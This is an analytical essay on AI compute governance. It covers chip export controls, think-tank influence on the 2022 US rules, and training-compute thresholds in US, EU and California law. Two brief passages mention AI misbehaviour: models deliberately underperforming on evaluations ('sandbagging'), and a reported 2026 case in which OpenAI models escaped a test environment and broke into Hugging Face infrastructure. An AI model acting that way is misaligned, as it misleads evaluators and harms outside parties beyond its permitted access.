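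Distributed training could undo even this advantage, because 400,000 chips spread over a hundred sites would look much like ordinary business. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training on large numbers of linked gaming chips technically infeasible, but knew of no fundamental reason it could never work. They also expected distributed runs to remain enormously expensive. An inspector who tracked chip purchases might therefore still find a distributed run that satellite images would not reveal.

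### Chinese chipmaking

The concentration of supply is useful only while it lasts. Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines range from pre-commercial production by 2030 to commercial scale in the late 2030s. Whether that is long enough depends on when transformative AI arrives. In their 2025 strategy essay, Berger and Oehlsen cited a median forecast of June 2033 for artificial general intelligence from users of the prediction site Metaculus. If that date and the slower forecast for Chinese lithography are both right, the supply chain will stay concentrated through the period that worries the funder most, but it might not if China mass-produces advanced chips by the early 2030s.

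EUV machines may also be the wrong focus. Chinese firms can use larger numbers of weaker chips, and some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. Both options require more money and electricity. They make controls less effective but don't defeat them, since a country that must spend several times as much for the same compute will usually have less of it.

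*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the whole approach on grounds of timing. If transformative AI is close, according to the post, policy on chip production comes too late to matter. If it is far off, the country that gets the most benefit from AI will win, whoever makes the chips. After an exchange with Erich Grunewald in the comments, the author added that export controls on chips probably would matter. That concession seems right, because a new factory takes years to affect the supply of compute, while a ban on sales affects it with the next shipment.

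### Concentration of power

A government that can grant or refuse compute has power over anyone who wants to build advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, that an authoritarian government might use its control of compute against dissidents, and that an attacker who seized a remote off switch could disable computers that people's safety depends on. Giving several parties a veto over large training runs would stop any one of them from acting alone, but it would also let each of them block useful work.

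They propose to limit the controls to industrial-scale AI computing. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They would add judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and a review of the rules at least once a year. Limiting the scope protects people who own laptops or games consoles well. It does much less to limit political power, because access to the few chips still covered determines who can build frontier AI. Limiting that power would depend on the legal safeguards, which bind only governments that respect their courts.

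A government also won't necessarily use its control of compute for safety, since the properties that make compute attractive to people worried about catastrophe make it equally attractive to a great power with other aims. In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed rules on the sale and use of advanced chips across most of the world. In Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, the political scientist Henry Farrell described them as an attempt to turn America's chokepoint on high-end semiconductors into control of AI globally. The rules' main purpose was to keep the most advanced AI from China while still allowing most other countries some access.

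Some later proposals would have governments collect information without requiring licenses. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says governments should avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone could easily misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends a fully verifiable data center, test facilities for AI hardware, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without another country's cooperation. Monitoring gives a government less direct power than licensing does, but it is harder for the public to check how that power is used when intelligence agencies do the monitoring.

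### A sharper race with China

Chip controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on the risks that motivate them. In a comment on the same forum (*alesziegler's quick takes*), alesziegler argued that the United States had imposed restrictions on China normally kept for pariah states, while not otherwise treating it as one, and that China therefore has less to lose by acting like a pariah, including through military aggression. This is one person's reasoning, without evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply even if powerful AI were a long way off.

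The usual reply is that a country well ahead of its rivals can pause to fix a safety problem, while one that is only a month ahead probably won't. IFP recommends extending the American lead for this sort of reason, and Berger and Oehlsen think it is very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and a rival that feels shut out may take more risks to catch up.

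People who worry about advanced AI still disagree about which effect is larger. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists both imposing and removing export controls on China among the plans under discussion, and says there is some truth in many of them. Under the 2020 formula, anyone who thinks tighter chip controls are equally likely to help or harm, and by the same amount, should spend nothing to promote them.

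Verification looks better by that test. The United States has to know where chips go if it wants to deny them to China, and the two countries have to check each other's compliance if they want an agreement to limit AI. A device that verifies a chip's location or use helps in both cases, so a donor can fund it without deciding which plan is right. In 2023, Muehlhauser hoped to combine the two plans: the United States would move first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with the October 2022 controls.

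### What the funder said in 2025

The organization's public strategy emphasizes compute less than the 2023 list did. Berger and Oehlsen divide the work into three parts: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and capacity, which mostly means trained people and competent institutions. Their examples include model evaluations, forecasts, security against the theft of dangerous systems, and laws that require large developers to adopt safety practices, but not chip controls. They mention semiconductors only when describing competition between the United States and China.

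Open Philanthropy's recruitment material from about the same time had a similar emphasis. An advertisement for a policy adviser listed transparency, security and testing standards, government capacity and international frameworks as possible first goals. Another, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, advertised a governance job covering information security, model evaluations and companies' safety frameworks.

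Yet Open Philanthropy was asking for work on compute. The August 2025 version of its *Request for proposals* named compute governance and cybersecurity for model weights as examples of the technical governance work it wanted. It also listed seven pieces of research that Open Philanthropy might have funded, including *Secure, Governable Chips* and a study of national competitiveness in the semiconductor supply chain. Another document described people Open Philanthropy hoped would enter the field. The first was a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia, TSMC or ASML who wanted to develop hardware measures to reduce AI risk.

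The difference probably reflects audience and level of detail. Berger and Oehlsen were explaining a broad program to the public, in a series that went on to argue for more donors, and they wanted the work to remain bipartisan, which makes chip controls an awkward example. The funder made a $240,597 grant on enforcing chip export controls in March 2025, so it had probably not lost interest in them. But the essay suggests that chip controls were not the center of its strategy. Compute seems to have been one tool among several, and the funder was more comfortable advocating visibility and security in its own name.

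The call also helps explain why so few grants are labeled as compute grants. For a first grant, the organization usually preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it wanted other funders to support smaller projects. Two of its three earmarked compute grants fell below that range. It closed the call on January 25, 2026, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* now says that staff will spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves.

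## Did Georgetown's chip research shape the 2022 export controls?

In January 2021, CSET published a plan for using export controls to keep China dependent on imported chips. The United States imposed controls on chips and chipmaking tools on October 7, 2022. The controls on tools look much like CSET's plan, but the controls on chips go against it, because CSET wanted China to keep buying advanced chips for civilian uses. CSET probably had some influence, mainly because Saif Khan, who wrote the plan, went to work at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. The extent of that influence is hard to judge because the government had been moving in the same direction since 2019.

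### CSET's plan

Khan and Mann's 2020 primer focused on hardware because software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, according to CSET's summary. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's Law. As transistors shrank to a few atoms across, each further reduction cost more, and specialized AI chips began to take market share from general-purpose ones. A developer therefore needed chips that were both specialized and recent. Training a leading system could already cost $100 million, and almost no one could have afforded ten times that to use older chips.

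Chinese companies did design AI chips, but they were far behind, relied on American design software and mostly used foreign factories. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published the same month, proposed preserving this dependence by restricting sales of chipmaking tools. The Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, which needed equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn argued that if those countries refused to sell it, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future.

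American controls at the time did little to stop such sales. Khan (2020) reviewed them that October in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* and found that permissive licensing had helped exports grow, with exports of chipmaking tools more than doubling. According to CSET's summary of the review, the controls on Chinese military buyers probably did not cover GPUs, the chips developers use most for training.

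In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) recommended that the United States and its allies first deny Chinese factories the tools, materials and software needed to make advanced chips. If that failed or proved politically impossible, they should restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese chip designers use. Once they had ensured that China would depend on imported chips, they should decide who in China could have them.

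China was especially vulnerable on tools because it had spent so little on making its own. In an initial round of subsidies, 65 percent of the money went to factories and only 8 percent to tools and materials. Khan listed the equipment that only a few countries could supply:

- The Netherlands alone made EUV machines.
- The Netherlands and Japan were the only suppliers of argon fluoride immersion scanners, older lithography machines that project deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water.
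- The United States, Japan and Britain supplied tools for atomic layer etching, which removes extremely thin layers of material.
- American firms had 96 percent of the market for chip design software.

Lithography was the simplest target. Each machine suits particular generations of chips, and a factory that can't get the right one has no reason to buy the rest of the production line. Because the Dutch government might refuse to cooperate, Khan also described a version in which the United States and Japan controlled other tools without the Dutch, and a broader one that covered everything. He thought the broader version might persuade the Dutch and Japanese because the United States would also give up sales.

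The plan also needed a cutoff. Engineers call each generation of chipmaking a "node" and name it after a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Khan compared four options:

| Deny tools for | Cost of using chips outside the cutoff, relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese tool market affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
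| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | $0 |

The 45 nm cutoff was the boldest, but it would cost toolmakers the most, and China already had many factories at that level. The 5 nm cutoff would cost toolmakers nothing and achieve little. Khan thought 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted both chips and the means of making them. An exporter needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power:

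score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 was just over the threshold. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Data transfer matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection without changing the processor. It did this with the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second. According to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, BIS concluded that the weaker chips sold to China offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

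BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to cover many more chips and chipmaking tools. The new rule dropped the data-transfer condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. It also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a Chinese buyer could have matched one banned chip with several smaller ones.

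For factories, BIS set the limits by type of chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a license to supply any Chinese factory that made:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it;
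- DRAM, a type of working memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND flash, a type of storage, with 128 layers or more.

American citizens and companies also needed a license to help such factories. The requirement could stop an American engineer from servicing a machine already in China.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply such controls to goods made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into producing them. BIS wrote two new versions of this rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also extended an existing version to 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that face special license requirements. TSMC uses American equipment, so it needed permission to make advanced chips for Chinese customers even though its factories are in Taiwan.

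BIS expected the chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra license applications a year. It would review most of them under a presumption of denial, rejecting them unless the applicant could show a good reason for an exception.

### How closely the rule followed the plan

| Issue | Khan in January 2021 | BIS in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
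| Cutoff for logic chips | 28 nm or 16 nm preferred | 16 or 14 nm, non-planar |
| Memory factories | No separate cutoff | Cutoffs for DRAM and NAND |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones, with conditions | Case-by-case review |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | Acted alone after consulting them |
| AI chips for civilian use | Broadly permit | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese supercomputers | Deny chips | Presumption of denial |
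| Foreign-made chips | Use the direct product rule narrowly | Two new versions, one extended |
| Foreign workers in the United States | Light restrictions | No license needed under the new chip control |
| Cloud computing | Vet large customers | No controls |

The rule matches the plan most closely on tools. Khan had complained that licensing officers usually approved sales under case-by-case review, and for Chinese-owned factories BIS replaced that approach with the presumption of denial he wanted. BIS also chose one of his two preferred cutoffs. Khan had noted that non-planar chips usually start at 16 nm, and BIS drew the line the same way. That match is weak evidence of influence, because the whole industry changed its transistor design at about that size, and an official with no knowledge of CSET's work could easily have drawn the same line.

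BIS at first departed from Khan's advice on allies. He had warned that broad unilateral controls might drive customers to foreign suppliers and cause the American chip industry to decline. BIS described its chip control as unilateral but promised to replace it if other countries agreed on a joint one. Japan announced controls on chipmaking tools in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Within eight months, the United States had roughly the coalition Khan wanted, having given up its own sales first, as his broad version suggested.

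The biggest difference is over AI chips. Khan wanted governments to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human-rights violators and companies that worked with the military, but allow sales to other buyers. He argued that a broad ban would needlessly harm China's civilian economy and could severely damage American chipmakers. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year China spent subsidizing its own industry. For AI chips, he proposed that sellers report who was buying them and how many. Governments would then restrict buyers who developed AI for the military, or in unsafe or unethical ways that might set off a race to the bottom.

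BIS instead restricted chips by performance, regardless of the buyer. One likely reason is China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces. When BIS explained its limits on American help for Chinese factories, it wrote that this policy made it harder to tell which items were for forbidden uses. The same argument applies to chips, because Khan's approach works only if an exporter can tell a civilian buyer from a military one.

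Khan also warned in 2021 that a Chinese customer could set up a shell company and rent computing power from an American cloud provider, and he proposed checks on large purchases. BIS did not include these checks in the 2022 controls. The Commerce Department has since issued a rule on China's remote access to advanced compute, which Kurland discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). The rule came more than five years after Khan's proposal, and by then many others had pointed out the problem.

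### Evidence of influence

In the background section of the 2022 rule, BIS explained its reasons by citing the intelligence community's 2021 threat assessment and several of its own earlier rules. It did not cite CSET or any other think tank. That omission is only weak evidence against CSET's influence, because an agency that justifies a rule on national security grounds has good reason to cite intelligence, even if the idea came from elsewhere.

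BIS also issued the rule without asking for comments first, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. Advance comments would have shown which groups asked for which provisions. BIS accepted comments afterward, until December 12, 2022. CSET did send BIS a comment on the security of chip supply chains, but it was about disruptions such as natural disasters and geopolitical events. That comment shows that CSET was in contact with BIS, but not that CSET helped write the controls.

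The movement of staff is better evidence, and Khan is the most important case. In October 2026 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that he had spent a couple of years at the NSC. The host, Jordan Schneider, remembered talking to Khan in 2023, when Khan was at Commerce. Khan was therefore probably at the NSC when the administration prepared the rule. Schneider credited him with helping to create the export control system and called him perhaps his favorite example of "posting-to-policy". But Schneider was giving a guest a friendly introduction, and his praise is not evidence of who wrote which clause.

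Khan's own explanation is that CSET researchers had time to prepare. Before many people cared about chip policy, they could think about what would matter in a few years and have ideas "on the shelf for when the policy window opened". At the NSC there were emergencies every day, and officials without a detailed agenda could spend all their time reacting. Officials also had to judge between companies with different interests, on some of the most technical subjects in government. Khan thought people who had already studied the subject at a think tank were more effective.

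Khan's explanation is plausible, and it fits the rule's controls on factories. His comparison of four options would have been very useful to an official who needed a cutoff quickly, especially if Khan himself was that official. But he was launching a think tank when he gave the interview, so he had reason to emphasize the value of think tanks. His explanation also doesn't account for the chip controls. If he brought his 2021 views into government, either he changed his mind about civilian buyers or someone overruled him.

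Matheny, CSET's first director, later worked in the White House too. He was much more senior than Khan, but he had run the center rather than written its chip papers, so his appointment is weaker evidence of those papers' influence. Another contributor, Tarun Chhabra, co-wrote a February 2020 CSET report about working with allies on AI.

Open Philanthropy had hoped for moves like Khan's. In 2019 it listed preparing staff, students and others for "key roles within the policy community" as one of CSET's main goals. But CSET also recruited people who already had government careers, including former CIA, Pentagon and Department of Homeland Security officials on its founding team. Some of these recruits would probably have returned to government without CSET. The center's contribution is easier to see in Khan's case, because he wrote the relevant research there before he took the job.

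The government also did not depend on CSET for expertise. Chris McGuire, a career official for more than a decade, was the NSC's deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*.

### Other explanations for the controls

The US government had already used most of the 2022 rule's methods on individual companies. It put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in May 2019, four months after CSET opened. After Huawei switched to suppliers outside the United States, the Commerce Department in 2020 required licenses for chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment, and TSMC complied. In 2019, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's license to ship EUV machines to China. By January 2021, the United States had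 also put controls on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

Khan described all these measures in his plan, so he was partly building on existing policy. China hawks in the first Trump administration had already seen American dominance in design software and chipmaking tools as a way to pressure China, according to the journal American Affairs. They wanted to punish particular companies and push back against Chinese subsidies. CSET's version was more systematic, with a list of suppliers, a choice of cutoffs and estimates of the cost, but CSET was not alone in having the basic idea of using these chokepoints.

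The controls on AI chips had a more immediate precedent. In the months before October 2022, BIS had restricted individual companies' sales of chips that it considered essential for highly capable AI. The October rule turned those restrictions into a general standard. This could explain why BIS regulated chips by performance, which was not what CSET had recommended.

Military concerns go back further still. In 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's Tianhe supercomputers were used in nuclear weapons work. In the 2022 rule, BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision (64-bit) operations a second, or 200 quadrillion at single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a 35-foot cube. AI training mostly uses lower precision, while physics simulations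 often need 64 bits, so old worries about weapons design probably shaped this part of the rule more than research on AI chips did.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, is another possible source. In March 2021 it recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines. This nearly matches the lithography part of Khan's plan, published two months earlier. But the commission was not independent of CSET, since Matheny was one of its members. CSET's ideas may have reached the government through the commission, or both groups may have drawn on the same experts and facts about the industry.

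Organizations other than the grantees made similar proposals. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020), published three months before Khan's plan, dealt specifically with export controls on chipmaking tools and described a "long-running debate" over whether such exports to China endangered American security. CSPC's *The Race for Semiconductor Supremacy* (2021) called for an alliance of democracies to counter China's economic practices. Neither group would have needed Khan's research to know that China bought its most advanced equipment abroad.

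The United States would therefore probably have imposed some broad chip controls by the early 2020s even if CSET had never existed. CSET may have changed how quickly officials could write workable rules for chipmaking tools, and how well they understood the costs. That could still be valuable, since a badly chosen cutoff might have cost toolmakers billions of dollars in sales while leaving Chinese factories with the machines that mattered. The claim that CSET was responsible for the controls as a whole is much too strong, particularly for the limits on AI chips.

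### A lead over China

If CSET did help, it is unclear whether its funder, Open Philanthropy, got what it wanted. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. It was drawing on *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that superiority is not the same as security, because it does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which arise from the behavior of a whole system rather than any one part. He gave the First World War as an example. For AI, Open Philanthropy was concerned about arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons, and it warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

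Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET's advice on advanced AI might be premature, because the risks were so speculative and poorly understood, and that the center might bring about regulation too early by drawing attention to the subject. But it thought CSET shared its caution and could communicate carefully.

The Biden administration defended its policy largely as a way to maintain superiority. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, a goal with no natural stopping point, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described the controls as an attempt to degrade China's ability to catch up and an unprecedented departure from the principles of an integrated global economy. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of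 AI Competition*, Chhabra argued that without the controls the United States would be in a much tighter race, which it should not want for national security reasons.

These positions can be compatible. A lead can allow more time for safety work, and keeping chips from a rival's weapons programs could reduce danger directly. The funder objected to pursuing superiority single-mindedly, not to having it. But BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, and did not mention accidents with advanced AI in the rule's background section.

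CSET's plan was closer to the funder's thinking. Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips partly so that democracies could influence how it used them. He recommended against controls with a purely economic purpose, and he suggested that the United States offer to relax the strictest controls if China ended its chip subsidies. His proposal would also have let Chinese developers keep buying AI chips if they worked safely and stayed away from the military, which would have given them a reason to do both. Under the 2022 rule, Chinese laboratories faced a presumption of denial regardless of how safely they worked.

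## How did compute thresholds get from research into law?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in October 2023. The EU AI Act set a lower one, 10^25. Researchers at RAND helped draft the executive order, a more direct influence than any on record for CSET's chip research. But nobody has documented who chose 10^26, and GovAI published its fullest defense of thresholds in May 2024, after both numbers were in the texts.

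### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two figures: the number of parameters, which are a model's weights, and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So

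training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. (In some models only part of the network works on each token, and then only those parameters count.)

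Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For closed models, outsiders often have to guess at both the model and hardware figures. The estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and a fifth of the American threshold. An error of a factor of two would not change which law covered GPT-4, but it could easily do so for a model closer to a threshold.

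The total also depends on what counts as training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at GovAI, recommended counting only pre-training, the large run in which a model learns from most of its data. They pointed out that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and that many downstream companies fine-tune the same model and would each have to measure it again. The preamble to the EU AI Act instead suggests adding up all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including to produce synthetic data. The GovAI advice looks weaker now than in 2024, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training.

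### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and describe a chain of loose connections between the two. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. Even if each of these links is fairly strong, the overall connection can be much weaker. For illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.5.

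They favored compute anyway because a regulator can get an estimate before training starts. A developer has to plan a run that costs millions of dollars, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that trims a run to stay under the threshold will generally get a worse model, unless it has also found a more efficient method.

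Tests of what a model can do are more relevant to its risks than the amount of compute used to train it, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Companies can choose the tests that suit them, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". Even without these problems, a test cannot easily prove that a model lacks a capability.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^25 run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. A survey Heim co-led three months earlier put the cost of a 10^26 run at $100 million or more. By either estimate, few universities or startups would have to comply.

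They therefore proposed two stages. A developer whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The developer might have to take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, but could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. EU law already takes a similar approach to large websites, requiring a platform with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks it creates, whether or not it has done any harm. Most rules on AI would not depend on compute, since a small model can discriminate between job applicants or infringe copyright just as a large one can.

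A compute threshold does more harm by missing a dangerous model than by catching a harmless one, because unnecessary testing is a smaller problem than a dangerous model that nobody may look at until something goes wrong. This is a reason to set the threshold low, but a low threshold also adds the cost of supervising many harmless models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU had chosen to cover those models, while the United States had decided to wait for the next generation.

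### What the 2023 order required

A company above the 10^26 threshold had to notify the government, share its safety test results, and report how it protected its model's weights. The order did not require anyone to do the testing or protect the weights. Heim and Koessler thought having to report would push companies to do both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

The order's lower threshold of 10^23, for biological models, had less research behind it and would not have covered AlphaFold 2. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more laboratories could build one that crossed a given threshold. Researchers also knew little about how these tools' abilities grow with compute, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a threshold made sense for them.

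By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, although one model's estimated training compute exceeded the biological threshold. Because companies had to report planned runs, the order may have given officials useful information even if no finished model crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. In June 2026, Trump issued his own order on frontier models, with a plan to vet advanced models for national security risks 30 days before release, according to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

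Few people had written about compute thresholds before Biden's order. Heim and Koessler list only four works that proposed using them, two from 2023. Muehlhauser's April 2023 list also included a compute cutoff for controls on exporting models. The people who had developed the idea were a small group with ties to one funder, so officials are more likely to have got it from them than if dozens of unconnected experts had been proposing it.

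### RAND's part in drafting it

Politico reported on December 15, 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the article in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the thresholds. Cruz also wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it.

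RAND replied, again in Cruz's words, that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a think tank can send its initial recommendations as draft text and government lawyers can then rewrite every line. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final order would settle the matter. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail.

Cruz was a critic of the order, which he described as a plan to control speech. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. But RAND conceded some involvement, so the claim that it took part in drafting the order does not depend on his opinion.

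Cruz's own addition to the evidence is weaker. He wrote that the order captured all six recommendations made by Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's center for technology and security policy. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) was his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House, some of the same people worked on both the testimony and the order, so the match adds little to the evidence from the drafting. Alstott may also have known what the White House was planning, since he had worked there earlier in the Biden administration.

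The order's threshold triggered only a duty to report, so RAND's influence, however large, did not get its leaders the licensing requirement they had asked for. In April 2023, Alstott circulated a proposal to make developers of advanced AI get a license, which would "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, according to an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the proposal was not yet final. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress.

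Open Philanthropy's role is harder to establish than RAND's. Two of its gifts to RAND came in April 2023, the month of Alstott's proposal, and in October, the month of the order. A RAND spokesperson said the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so they did not need a grant to get officials' attention. The gifts may have paid for staff time on the order, but no published breakdown shows whether they did.

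Nor is there evidence that RAND proposed the number 10^26. Cruz's summary connects RAND only with Section 4 as a whole.

### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

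The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users and the quality of the training data. This arrangement is very close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, but their paper came out after legislators had settled the text, so it could not have inspired the arrangement. They described the Act as largely consistent with their advice and did not claim credit for it.

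A group of influential scholars in China has also advocated compute thresholds, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), and an early Chinese draft law listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". This makes it harder to attribute thresholds in general to one donor's grantees, although the Chinese scholars may well have read the same papers.

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the American executive order. The Biden administration used it again in its January 2025 rules on AI exports, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's legislators probably kept a figure that companies and officials already knew, though they might have arrived at such a round number independently. If RAND did help choose the number, its influence would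 extend to laws it had no part in drafting.

California also received advice much like GovAI's. In comments to the state's working group on frontier models, LawAI (2025), a legal research group, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended pairing them with capability evaluations and other tests. It wanted a definition that tracked risk, was hard to circumvent and could change over time. SB 53 uses compute as a filter, but it also makes the duty to report incidents depend on compute and, unlike the EU's rules, does not allow a dangerous model below the threshold to be designated.

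A compute threshold may also achieve little if the duties it triggers are narrow. Under SB 53, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm that has already happened, so a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone dies or is injured as a result. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* found a similar gap in Europe. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. Despite this gap, OpenAI told European regulators in July 2026 when its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they don't bind companies or courts.

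### Cheaper training

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in July 2024, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and had described the existing laws inaccurately. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy, and cited her for the point. Her criticism would be far more damaging to a law that banned every model above a certain size than it is to one that uses size to decide which models to test.

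But a first filter still has to catch the dangerous models, and better algorithms make that harder every year. Suppose that some worrying capability takes 10^26 operations today and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After t years, the same capability takes

10^26 / 3^t operations.

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls after two years to 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer could then build a model with the worrying capability using a ninth of SB 53's compute threshold. The model would still be just above the EU threshold, but an equivalent one built about five weeks later would fall below it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the compute needed would fall below the EU threshold after a little over three years. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured efficiency gains, so the tripling rate is an assumption.

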